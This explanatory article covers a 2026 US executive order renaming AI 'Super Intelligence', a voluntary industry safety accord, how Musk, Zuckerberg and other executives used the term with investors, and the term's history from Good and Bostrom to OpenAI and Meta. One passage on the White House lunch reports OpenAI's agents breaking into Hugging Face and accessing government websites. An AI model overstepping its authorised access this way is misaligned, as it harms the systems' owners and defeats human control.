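# Musk, Zuckerberg and the switch from "AI" to "super intelligence" in 2026

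## What happened between September and December 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered United States federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Researchers already used a nearly identical word, "superintelligence", for an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. The same day, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who were among the executives at lunch with Trump that day, used the new vocabulary on calls with investors three weeks later, while the heads of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft kept saying "AI" on theirs.

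News reports often conflate the "super intelligence" label, the executive order and the safety accord. Private individuals and companies may adopt the label or ignore it. Executive Order 14434, published on the government's website as The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), is a written instruction from the president that executive agencies must follow. Such an order needs no vote in Congress, but it cannot rewrite a statute. This one covers what federal agencies call the technology, and its stated requirements don't apply to private companies, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump’s Order* (2026). The accord covers safety, and its signatories are companies. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported the order and the accord as separate documents from the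 same day.

### The two men and their companies

Elon Musk is chief executive of Tesla and of SpaceX, which builds rockets and runs a satellite internet service. He also founded xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, which later merged into SpaceX. The AI business was called SpaceXAI until Musk renamed it SpaceXSI, a change the Polish computer magazine PC Format covered in *Musk oraz Zuckerberg ulegają Trumpowi i wymieniają AI na SI* (2026). By the end of October, trade commentary was using the new name without explanation, as Parekh did in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* (2026) when he described Anthropic, a competing AI developer, as SpaceXSI's biggest customer.

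Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook and heads its parent company, Meta, which also owns Instagram and WhatsApp. In 2025 he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division for advanced AI.

Both men's companies build large general-purpose AI models, as do OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Alphabet's subsidiary Google (Gemini). A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the accord's signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Unlike the other signatories, Nvidia mainly designs the chips on which other companies train and run their models.

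Musk and Zuckerberg used the term "super intelligence" on earnings calls, where a listed company's executives discuss the quarter's results with investors and analysts. Executives spend most of these calls on money, and in late October that largely meant money tied to AI. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) concluded from the Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon results that demand for AI was hot and spending on it "monstrous".

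### The dates

- September 22: Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the term AI makes the technology sound fake and proposed "super intelligence" instead. He hoped the whole world would take the new term up, according to the South Korean journalist 문 (2026), in *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*. After the speech the State Department instructed American diplomats to use it.
- September 29: Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. He and the six companies signed the accord, and he signed the order.
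- October 8: On Truth Social, his social network, Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" The order itself sets no penalty for using the old term, as Scribner (2026), in *Trump*, pointed out that day.
- October 21: Tesla and Meta held their third-quarter earnings calls, and Musk and Zuckerberg each used a form of the new wording.
- October 28 and 29: Alphabet and Microsoft reported their results on the Wednesday and Amazon on the Thursday. Alphabet lost about half a trillion dollars of market value over its spending. Amazon's revenue rose 12 percent to about $202 billion, just under what analysts had expected.
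- Early December: Super Intelligence is still the government's official name. In the order Trump had given his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported, and that period ended on November 28.

### The lunch

The executives came to Washington at an awkward moment for their industry. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had broken into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The New Indian Express, describes what followed. In the week before the lunch, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had tried to get into an Australian government site. Over the weekend it disclosed that they had also accessed the websites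 of three US federal agencies, and on the Monday it cancelled the release of its latest model. Meanwhile, members of Congress faced growing pressure from voters who feared for their jobs and wanted AI development curbed or slowed.

Some of the pressure for rules came from inside the industry. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, had both called for more government oversight in the preceding weeks, according to *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei had also dined privately with Trump on the Sunday. On the day of the lunch, a group of researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. Trump had treated the doomsday warnings as a hoax. He wanted to keep the United States ahead of China and preferred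 to let the industry write its own guidelines. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives and co-host of the lunch, also opposed a pause or heavy regulation.

The guest list, which Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained that morning and published in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, had 31 confirmed names. It included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Hock Tan of Broadcom and Sanjay Mehrotra of Micron from the chip industry. Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos were also on the list. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and companies, had two places, for its chief executive Alex Karp and its chief technology officer Shyam Sankar. The list also included software and security executives (Bill McDermott of ServiceNow, Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks and Brandon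 Rahbar Daniels of Exiger) and investors, among them Brad Gerstner, Chamath Palihapitiya and David Sacks, who had earlier been the White House "AI czar".

The government officials due to attend included Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman, the director of national intelligence and the national cyber director. The list also included Michael Kratsios, the science adviser to whom Trump would assign the legal definition later that day. Su and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, were the only women among the 31 guests.

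OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, represented the company because Altman was in San Francisco for its annual conference. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported midway through Altman's keynote that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Trump addressed reporters in the East Room of the White House, seated at a table between Huang and Musk. An Associated Press photograph shows Nadella, Brockman, Johnson, Su, Arora and Sacks among the executives and officials standing behind them. *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), the fullest account of the event, reports that Trump had posted a seating chart online that put Huang at his right and Musk at his left for the meal.

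His main message to the reporters was about self-regulation, in which companies set and check their own safety rules without a regulator that can punish them. He said the executives had agreed that they should police themselves. "There's a belief that there should be tremendous self-regulation," he said, adding that the Department of Justice and the FBI supplied regulation "automatically" anyway. He praised the "unbelievable feeling" in the room and said the executives wanted to do the right things. He also said that "we can't stifle" the technology and that the United States was leading by a lot.

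He also spoke about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Local opposition to them had been growing, and the group had discussed it over lunch. Trump said the companies would work to win over the towns where they build, and predicted that data centers were "going to be very popular".

On the name, he told reporters that he would make "super intelligence" the official term in government documents "because it's not artificial".

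Some guests were less cheerful than the president. Amodei raised safety concerns during the talks, according to a chief executive who was there. Karp told CNBC on his way in that the industry has to take responsibility for the dangers it already knows about.

The lunch was one of several AI events Trump held that Tuesday. In the morning he had unveiled America.gov, a website that uses AI to guide people to federal services. The meeting with the executives led to an accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarised as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The order came later that day, with a *Fact Sheet* (The White House, 2026) that opens under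 the words "Ushering in Super Intelligence". Trump also asked Congress to write the new terminology into law.

The technology executives' accord with Trump is a signed document, and Trump published its text on Truth Social. Zuckerberg had publicly set out his plans for "personal superintelligence" on July 30, 2025, fourteen months before the executives' lunch with Trump. Musk used both terms, telling Tesla's investors that its humanoid robots did not yet use any advanced "AI or SI". These facts correct a shorter account, in which the executives gave Trump their word over lunch and Musk and Zuckerberg then dropped "AI" to please him. PC Format ran a headline to much the same effect.

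## What "superintelligence" meant before the White House adopted it

Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues warned of an "intelligence explosion" on the day of the White House lunch. The phrase is more than sixty years old. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, used it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) for what would follow once people had built a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. He called such a machine "ultraintelligent", but the word didn't last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called much the same thing "superintelligence", the word AI companies picked up in the 2020s.

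### Good's argument

Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, and could design one better than itself. The new machine could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Collections of his sayings sometimes omit this condition, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does, which makes him sound more carefree than he was. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and he believed that human survival depended on building it early.

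Whether a single improved machine would lead to an intelligence explosion is less certain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out what that depends on. If AI speeds up AI research, and the research yields faster and more numerous AI systems, progress can keep accelerating. But if each further gain in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, progress stays slow even while computing power grows exponentially. The researchers expect some friction to make progress plateau eventually in any finite system, but nobody knows at what level. A machine could meet Good's definition by surpassing every human thinker, even if it then improved no further.

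### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a system that calculates brilliantly but doesn't understand people would not qualify. He left open whether the intellect runs on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and, although they can do things no individual can, they are much worse than one person at some tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

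In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom kept the definition broad but worded it more loosely, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", according to the notes for the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*. He then distinguished three forms such an intellect might take, which a later instalment of the notes, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises.

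A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in under nine hours, and the outside world would seem very slow to it.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best at jobs that split into parallel parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. It helps less than speed does with a task like looking up a fact online. One person working ten times as fast would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

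A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compared this difference to the gap between people and other animals. A chimpanzee would not learn algebra even if it thought faster or worked with a thousand others.

Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually bring about the other two, so in the long run they could all accomplish the same things. His bar for the collective form is very high, so it need not contradict his earlier remark about companies. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, an entry in an online reference work, gives his condition as performance that vastly outstrips any current cognitive system "across many very general domains". A carmaker does not meet that condition by outperforming any individual at building cars, which is only one domain.

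### Chess programs and artificial general intelligence

Computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist sceptical of Bostrom's warnings, explained in a lecture that Bostrom's definition needs the phrase "many domains" because machines already outdid humans at arithmetic and chess. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat cannot draft a contract or comfort a friend. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is similarly narrow, and Genewein and colleagues exclude it by name from superintelligence, along with AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go.

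Superintelligence is harder to distinguish from artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AGI usually means a system with roughly human ability across a wide range of tasks, but definitions differ on the exact level. Genewein and colleagues put it at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects many definitions, including OpenAI's: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

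Suppose a program could do the work of the average accountant, teacher and translator, and could learn most other office jobs to the same standard. Genewein and colleagues would class it as an AGI but not a superintelligence, because the best people in each job would still outperform it. If it improved until it matched the leading expert in every field but surpassed none of them, it would still not meet Bostrom's standard of "much smarter". Genewein and colleagues concede that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, and place it between their two categories.

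Their bar for superintelligence is higher than Bostrom's. They require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine much better than any living physicist, but not better than the whole profession, could meet Bostrom's standard in physics but not theirs. Both definitions require performance far above human level across a wide range of fields, and neither depends on who owns the system or what it is for.

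Writers often ignored these distinctions. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) says that the literature uses AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, and it includes the capacity for self-improvement in its own definition of ultraintelligence. Good had instead argued that this capacity followed from his definition.

### OpenAI's superalignment team

OpenAI used the word in something close to the research sense. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of making AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. In a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company explained that it focused on superintelligence rather than AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". Its plan relied on this difference, because current methods of training AI to behave well depend on people judging its work, and people could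 not reliably judge a system far above their own level. OpenAI therefore meant to build a roughly human-level automated researcher first and have it help with aligning superintelligence.

OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and wrote that it might lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". It gave a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike four years and promised them 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team never got that share, according to sources in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Both leaders left in May 2024, with Leike saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI folded the team's work into its other research groups.

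Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) described the team's job as making sure that AGI does not turn on humankind, though OpenAI had set aside the term "AGI" in its footnote. Sutskever kept the stronger term when he went on to found Safe Superintelligence, which Meta later tried and failed to buy.

### Meta's "personal superintelligence"

By mid-2025 the word had also become useful for recruiting. Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, called superintelligence "ill-defined" and its pursuit an increasingly common way for top AI companies to attract talent. Meta needed talent because its Llama 4 models had disappointed that spring and researchers were leaving. Its older research lab, FAIR, had never claimed to pursue superintelligence, and FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun, avoided even the term AGI.

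On June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg told employees in a memo that Meta would move all its AI work, including FAIR, into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, founder of the data-labeling company Scale AI, would lead it with the investor Nat Friedman. The memo named eleven researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gave the aim as "personal superintelligence for everyone". It did not define superintelligence, so reporters supplied their own definitions. Fortune (2025), which published the full text, explained it as AI that performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025) set a lower threshold, describing systems that do tasks "as well as or even better than humans". Three weeks earlier, Goldman had set a much higher one, describing AI that could surpass the collective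 intelligence of humanity. The definitions ranged from something like AGI to something beyond Bostrom's definition.

A month later, on July 30, Meta published *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter of about six hundred words by Zuckerberg. He began with an idea close to Good's, "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and wrote that superintelligence was now in sight. He then promised everyone a personal assistant, a superintelligence that "helps you achieve your goals", create things, have adventures, be a better friend and become the person you want to be. He wrote that it would know its user deeply, and that glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears would become people's main computing devices.

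He contrasted this with the aim of others in the industry who, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". He also acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and said Meta would need to be careful about what it released as open source, meaning software that anyone may copy and modify. He did not say when Meta would deliver superintelligence or how to test whether a system had reached it, though he called the rest of the decade decisive for the path the technology would take.

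Bostrom defined superintelligence by how capable a system is, whoever controls it, while Zuckerberg's letter described who should have it and what they should do with it. A pair of glasses that remembers names, plans a trip and suggests a kind message to a friend would deliver a good part of what Zuckerberg described, even if it were bad at physics. A machine in a government laboratory that outdid every living scientist would meet Bostrom's definition but be of no use to the people Zuckerberg was addressing. Zuckerberg may have meant that everyone should have a machine more capable than any human expert. On Meta's earnings call the same day as the letter, he defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". The word "personal" does not lower that standard, but most of the uses in the letter would not require AI that capable.

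Investors heard "personal superintelligence" long before Trump proposed "super intelligence." Fortune (2025) led its coverage of Meta's July 2025 results with "personal superintelligence for everyone" and noted that the company had spent $17 billion on capital investment in the quarter, mostly for AI infrastructure and data centers. Zuckerberg was still using the phrase in the first-quarter results that Meta (2026) released on April 29, five months before the lunch, saying, "We're on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people." exchange4media's *Meta on track for personal superintelligence* reproduced a Facebook post in which he repeated the sentence above a transcript of his remarks from the earnings call.

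In the same results, Meta mentioned Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs. By June, South (2026) was calling it Meta's "first superintelligence model" in an article for investors, *Meta's CEO Just Promised Superintelligence. He Thinks Everyone Will Have It*. South applied the word to a product already on the market, whereas Meta's release had used it only for the laboratory and the goal.

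### The call for a prohibition

Other people wanted to stop superintelligence, which Meta had named a division after. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for closing "the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence, compares dealing with a superintelligence to negotiating with a more advanced civilization.

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a short *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. It listed dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and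 Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

The signatories kept to the research sense of "superintelligence", meaning systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". They opened by granting that innovative AI tools might bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and their ban would not have covered a program that reads X-rays.

### Musk's words before September 2026

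Musk knew the researchers' meaning of the term by August 2014, when he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and warned that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The following year he gave $10 million for AI safety research, $1.5 million of which went toward a center led by Bostrom. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked laboratories to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

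Musk usually called the things his companies already made or sold "AI". He named his AI company xAI in 2023, and on Tesla's earnings calls he talked about "real-world AI", meaning the software that drives the cars and controls the robots.

Musk used "AGI" and "superintelligence" mainly for forecasts, without distinguishing sharply between them. At xAI's launch in July 2023, he predicted superintelligence in five or six years. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AGI would probably come within two years if it meant AI smarter than the smartest human. That standard is well above the median human level used by Genewein and colleagues, and closer to Bostrom's. An exception to his use of the terms for forecasts was his lawsuit against OpenAI, filed a few weeks before that interview, in which his lawyers argued that GPT-4 was already AGI. At an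 event for start-up founders in June 2025, he preferred the term "digital superintelligence", which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, and expected it that year or the next.

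## What Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives told investors

The business channel CNBC compared the chief executives' language just over a week after the Tesla and Meta calls of October 21, once Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had also reported. It contrasted Musk and Zuckerberg with Andy Jassy of Amazon, Pichai of Alphabet and Nadella of Microsoft, who had kept saying "AI".

EconoTimes repeated CNBC's comparison on October 30. Tom's Guide opened *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* with it on November 1, writing that Zuckerberg and Musk had "traded" the old term for the new one. "Traded" is too strong, because Musk used both terms in one sentence and Meta had been using Zuckerberg's phrase since 2025.

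CNBC compared what the executives said aloud. Companies also address investors in writing, through press releases, quarterly reports to the securities regulator and sometimes an annual letter to shareholders. Executives often choose their words on the spot during a call, while lawyers and finance staff review the quarterly reports. A new term in a report is therefore better evidence that the company decided to use it than the same term on a call. Several companies used different words on calls and in writing.

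### Tesla

Musk used the term "SI" in a discussion of humanoid robots. Tesla is developing one called Optimus. According to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), he told investors that deliveries to outside customers would start around the end of 2027. The first robots would do dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. Before then, Musk said, Tesla had to improve the robot's AI and electromechanical design and make it reliable enough not to wear out after a month of use.

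문 quotes the remark in Korean, which translates as "not actually using any kind of advanced AI or SI yet". The sentence has no subject, as Korean allows, so the quotation alone does not show whether Musk meant Tesla's robots or someone else's. EconoTimes reports that he was discussing demonstrations of humanoid robots, and according to Lambert he argued on the call that many such demonstrations look impressive but only run scripted routines, which would not hold up in the real world. He probably meant that the robots in those demonstrations follow a script and don't use advanced AI. He also promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that Tesla had not programmed in advance, which fits this reading.

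He did not present Tesla's own robot as finished either. The company was still working through problems with the AI architecture, and it lacked data. Tesla improves its driving software with recordings its cars make as people drive them, but it has no comparable fleet of robots. Musk proposed building 10,000 to 20,000 of them and letting them practise in what he calls an Optimus Academy. *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he compares the robots to small children, who are "sort of wobbly" at first and learn by playing. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software team, added that the robots would begin by watching people perform tasks. In the passages Stanciuc quotes, Musk talks about training data and play, and uses neither "AI" nor "SI".

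By "AI or SI", Musk may have meant the old and new names for the same technology, or two levels of ability, advanced AI and something beyond it. Before September 2026 he had used "superintelligence" mostly in forecasts of machines smarter than any human, which would favour the second reading. The abbreviation favours the first, because "SI" is the short form that the order prescribes for federal agencies, and Musk had earlier said "digital superintelligence" in full.

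Tesla used "SI" in a product heading in its third-quarter filing, EconoTimes reports, and told investors that it was spending on research and development to advance SI, software and fleet-based profits. It warned that this spending would reduce profitability in the current phase. Tesla's 2024 shareholder updates had used almost the same phrase, "AI, software and fleet-based profits". "SI" in the filing therefore covers the business Tesla used to call AI, and a reader who took it in Bostrom's sense would misunderstand what the company was spending money on.

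Tesla has not replaced the old term everywhere. The chip it plans to put into Optimus around April 2027 is still called AI5.

### SpaceX and the name SpaceXSI

Musk's other large company went further. Starting with its third-quarter report, SpaceX writes "SI" in place of "AI", according to 문.

By then Musk had already announced the new name for its AI business. When a follower on X asked whether he would take up Trump's suggestion, he reportedly replied that he would rename SpaceXAI as SpaceXSI. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) covered the exchange on October 12 and called him the "most visible convert so far".

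A name change commits a company more than a remark on a call does, because customers and competitors have to use the new name too.

It is less clear how Musk talks about the technology when he speaks for SpaceX. EconoTimes and 문 quote his spoken remarks from Tesla's call. Tom's Guide introduces him as the head of both companies and does not distinguish between them. The evidence for a switch at SpaceX is therefore limited to the report and the name.

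### Meta

Zuckerberg told investors on October 21 that Meta had been discussing "personal superintelligence" for more than a year. His staff memo and public letter, both from the summer of 2025, confirm this.

He repeated the memo's slogan in the results Meta published that afternoon, writing, "We hit major milestones this quarter toward delivering personal superintelligence for everyone." 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) reproduces the statement.

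문 reports that Zuckerberg said on the call that the goal is to deliver personalised "SI" to everyone. The abbreviation may well come from the Korean version, since Meta's English release spells the word out and EconoTimes quotes him as saying "personal superintelligence". If so, the translation made a 2025 slogan look like a use of the government's new label.

Zuckerberg also used "superintelligence" differently from the government. Under the order, Super Intelligence is the new name for AI, so the term covers every model Meta has released. In Zuckerberg's statement, superintelligence is something Meta is still working toward. Meta launched Muse and Muse Wonder during the quarter, and he called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", using the industry's ordinary term where the government's vocabulary would have allowed "SI model".

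EconoTimes and 문 report that he spoke of superintelligence on the call, but neither reports that he avoided the term "AI". There is no good evidence that he stopped using it.

Investors had practical reasons to ask what Zuckerberg meant by "personal superintelligence", his description of what Meta's spending on AI was meant to achieve. Meta's revenue for the quarter was $64.6 billion, slightly more than analysts had expected. But its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments, was minus $2.1 billion, the first negative quarter since it joined the stock market in 2012. Profit per share also fell far short of forecasts, though mainly because of a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement over teenagers' mental health.

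### Microsoft and the Yahoo Finance post

On the morning of October 22, Yahoo Finance said on X that Microsoft, Meta and IBM had "all ditched AI for SI" in "earnings releases this week". About a week later, CNBC reported that Nadella was still saying "AI". The two reports almost certainly refer to different documents, which would explain why they seem to contradict each other.

Microsoft published no quarterly results in the week of the Yahoo post. It reported on October 28, as Parekh noted. Yahoo Finance must therefore have meant another Microsoft document, most likely Nadella's annual letter to shareholders. The timing fits, because Microsoft's financial year ends in June and the letter usually comes out in October. The wording also fits, because the letter contains "SI" eight times, according to the count 문 reports.

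Microsoft's official transcript supports CNBC's account of the October 28 call. EconoTimes reported that Nadella listed "Designing AI to empower people" among the company's priorities.

Nadella used the new term prominently in the letter, writing that Microsoft was entering the era of SI and that the central question was how to produce the practical results that every country and company demands. The order's title, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", uses similar wording. Microsoft had already used "superintelligence" in the name of a research team it set up in November 2025, but in the letter Nadella applied the abbreviation to the present day.

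Even so, Microsoft did not "ditch" AI. Nadella said "AI" to investors on the call, and eight uses of "SI" in the letter do not show that it avoided "AI". If the letter did come out in the week of the Yahoo post, he used "SI" in the letter and then "AI" on the call, the reverse of what we would expect if Microsoft were gradually replacing "AI". Microsoft seems to have chosen its terms case by case.

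24/7 Wall St. drew a much bigger conclusion from the Yahoo post, calling the new wording "a coordinated shift" by three of the heaviest spenders in technology. It predicted that they would use the wording to justify their next round of investment. The post is its only evidence of coordination. Meta's phrase was more than a year old, so only the other two companies could have changed their wording that week, and one of them did not publish results. Free Press Journal had also reported ten days earlier that technology companies had not explicitly agreed to use the new name for AI, even though the accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title.

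### IBM and Nvidia

IBM did publish results that week, reporting revenue of $17.1 billion on October 21, so Yahoo Finance could have meant an actual earnings release. But its post is the only evidence that IBM switched terms. In the same post, Yahoo Finance described Microsoft's document wrongly and presented Meta's old slogan as a change, so the post is weak evidence of what IBM wrote and even weaker evidence that IBM dropped "AI".

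Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that superintelligence offers a big opportunity to advance discovery, productivity, security, health and prosperity. Free Press Journal, which reported the post on October 12, concluded that he had "fully embraced" the word. CNBC had no Nvidia earnings call to include, because the company's third quarter ends in late October and it reports several weeks after the others. Huang's post is not evidence of what Nvidia tells its investors, and he could have meant today's AI or something much more capable.

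### Amazon and Alphabet

Jassy still said "AI" more than a dozen times in his opening remarks on October 29, by CNBC's count.

Much of what Jassy told investors concerned competition between AI products. In *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, Millward (2026) reports his prediction that Bedrock, Amazon's service for businesses to run AI models from various developers, could become as large as the company's core business of renting out computing power. Jassy expected that within two or three years, six to eight models would be able to handle at least 95 percent of the work customers want done. Some would be better at reasoning, others at coding or visual tasks, and some would be faster or cheaper. He said he had learned in more than twenty years in technology "that there is not one tool to rule the world". "AI" was an adequate word for a market in which customers choose among several good tools.

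Jassy still used the term "AI" when he defended Amazon's spending. CNBC's headline on the results gave Amazon's free cash flow as minus $42.4 billion, a far larger shortfall than Meta's for the quarter. If companies needed new vocabulary to defend their investment, as 24/7 Wall St. suggested, Amazon would have had an obvious reason to adopt it.

Pichai also kept to "AI", although CNBC's count covers only Jassy. Google had signed the accord, and Pichai had attended the lunch and spoken at the press session with Trump afterwards. He has ten sentences in the transcript, Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), compared with 21 for Musk and 16 for Zuckerberg. Nadella had also been at the White House that day. Neither signing a document with "Super Intelligence" in its title nor appearing beside the president was enough to change how an executive spoke to investors a month later.

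*SIgh* (Siegler, 2026), a technology column published ten days before the Tesla and Meta calls, described the new term as a "litmus test of fealty" to Trump. Siegler thought that executives had little choice but to go along with it, because their companies would suffer if they refused. But Jassy, Pichai and Nadella all kept saying "AI" on their calls. Nadella's letter fits Siegler's expectation better than what he said on his call.

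### Who switched

SpaceX came closest to a full switch: it renamed its AI business and used "SI" in place of "AI" in a quarterly report. Tesla and Microsoft switched in part. Meta kept an existing slogan, and Amazon and Alphabet did not make the switch on their calls. There is too little evidence to say whether IBM switched, and Huang's post does not show which term Nvidia uses in its reports to investors. None of the executives is known to have stopped saying "AI" altogether.

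The two available word counts cannot rank the companies, since one covers "AI" in Jassy's speech and the other "SI" in Nadella's letter.

| Company | Spoken to investors, October 2026 | Written | Earlier usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Unconfirmed | "SI" in place of "AI" in the third-quarter report; AI business renamed SpaceXSI | xAI, then SpaceXAI |
| Tesla | "AI or SI" | "SI" in a product heading and in the description of research spending; chip still called AI5 | "AI", "real-world AI" |
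| Microsoft | "AI" | "SI" eight times in the shareholder letter | "AI"; a "superintelligence" research team since November 2025 |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence"; use of "AI" unconfirmed | "Personal superintelligence for everyone" in the results release | The same phrase since June 2025 |
| IBM | Unconfirmed | "SI", according to Yahoo Finance only | "AI" |
| Nvidia | No call in October | "Superintelligence" in a post by Huang on X | "AI" |
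| Amazon | "AI", more than a dozen times in Jassy's opening remarks | "AI" in its results | "AI" |
| Alphabet | "AI" | "AI" in its results | "AI" |

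## The executive order that made Super Intelligence the official US term

On September 22, 2026, Trump proposed renaming AI "super intelligence" in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported the same day that he wanted the term in official documents. By that evening, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026), on the military news site Defense One, had reported that Trump was renaming AI with "an existing term of art", the researchers' word "superintelligence".

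Trump then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc reports that they cast more than 50,000 votes, 65 percent of them for "super intelligence", and that the order cites no other consultation. The poll had no option to keep "artificial intelligence", so it does not show whether his followers wanted to replace that term.

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 a week after the speech. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) compares the order to his earlier ones renaming the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America and the Department of Defense the Department of War. Nobody was likely to think "Gulf of America" meant a different gulf, but "Super Intelligence" is easier to misunderstand because it sounds exactly like the researchers' word and covers far more.

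### What the order requires

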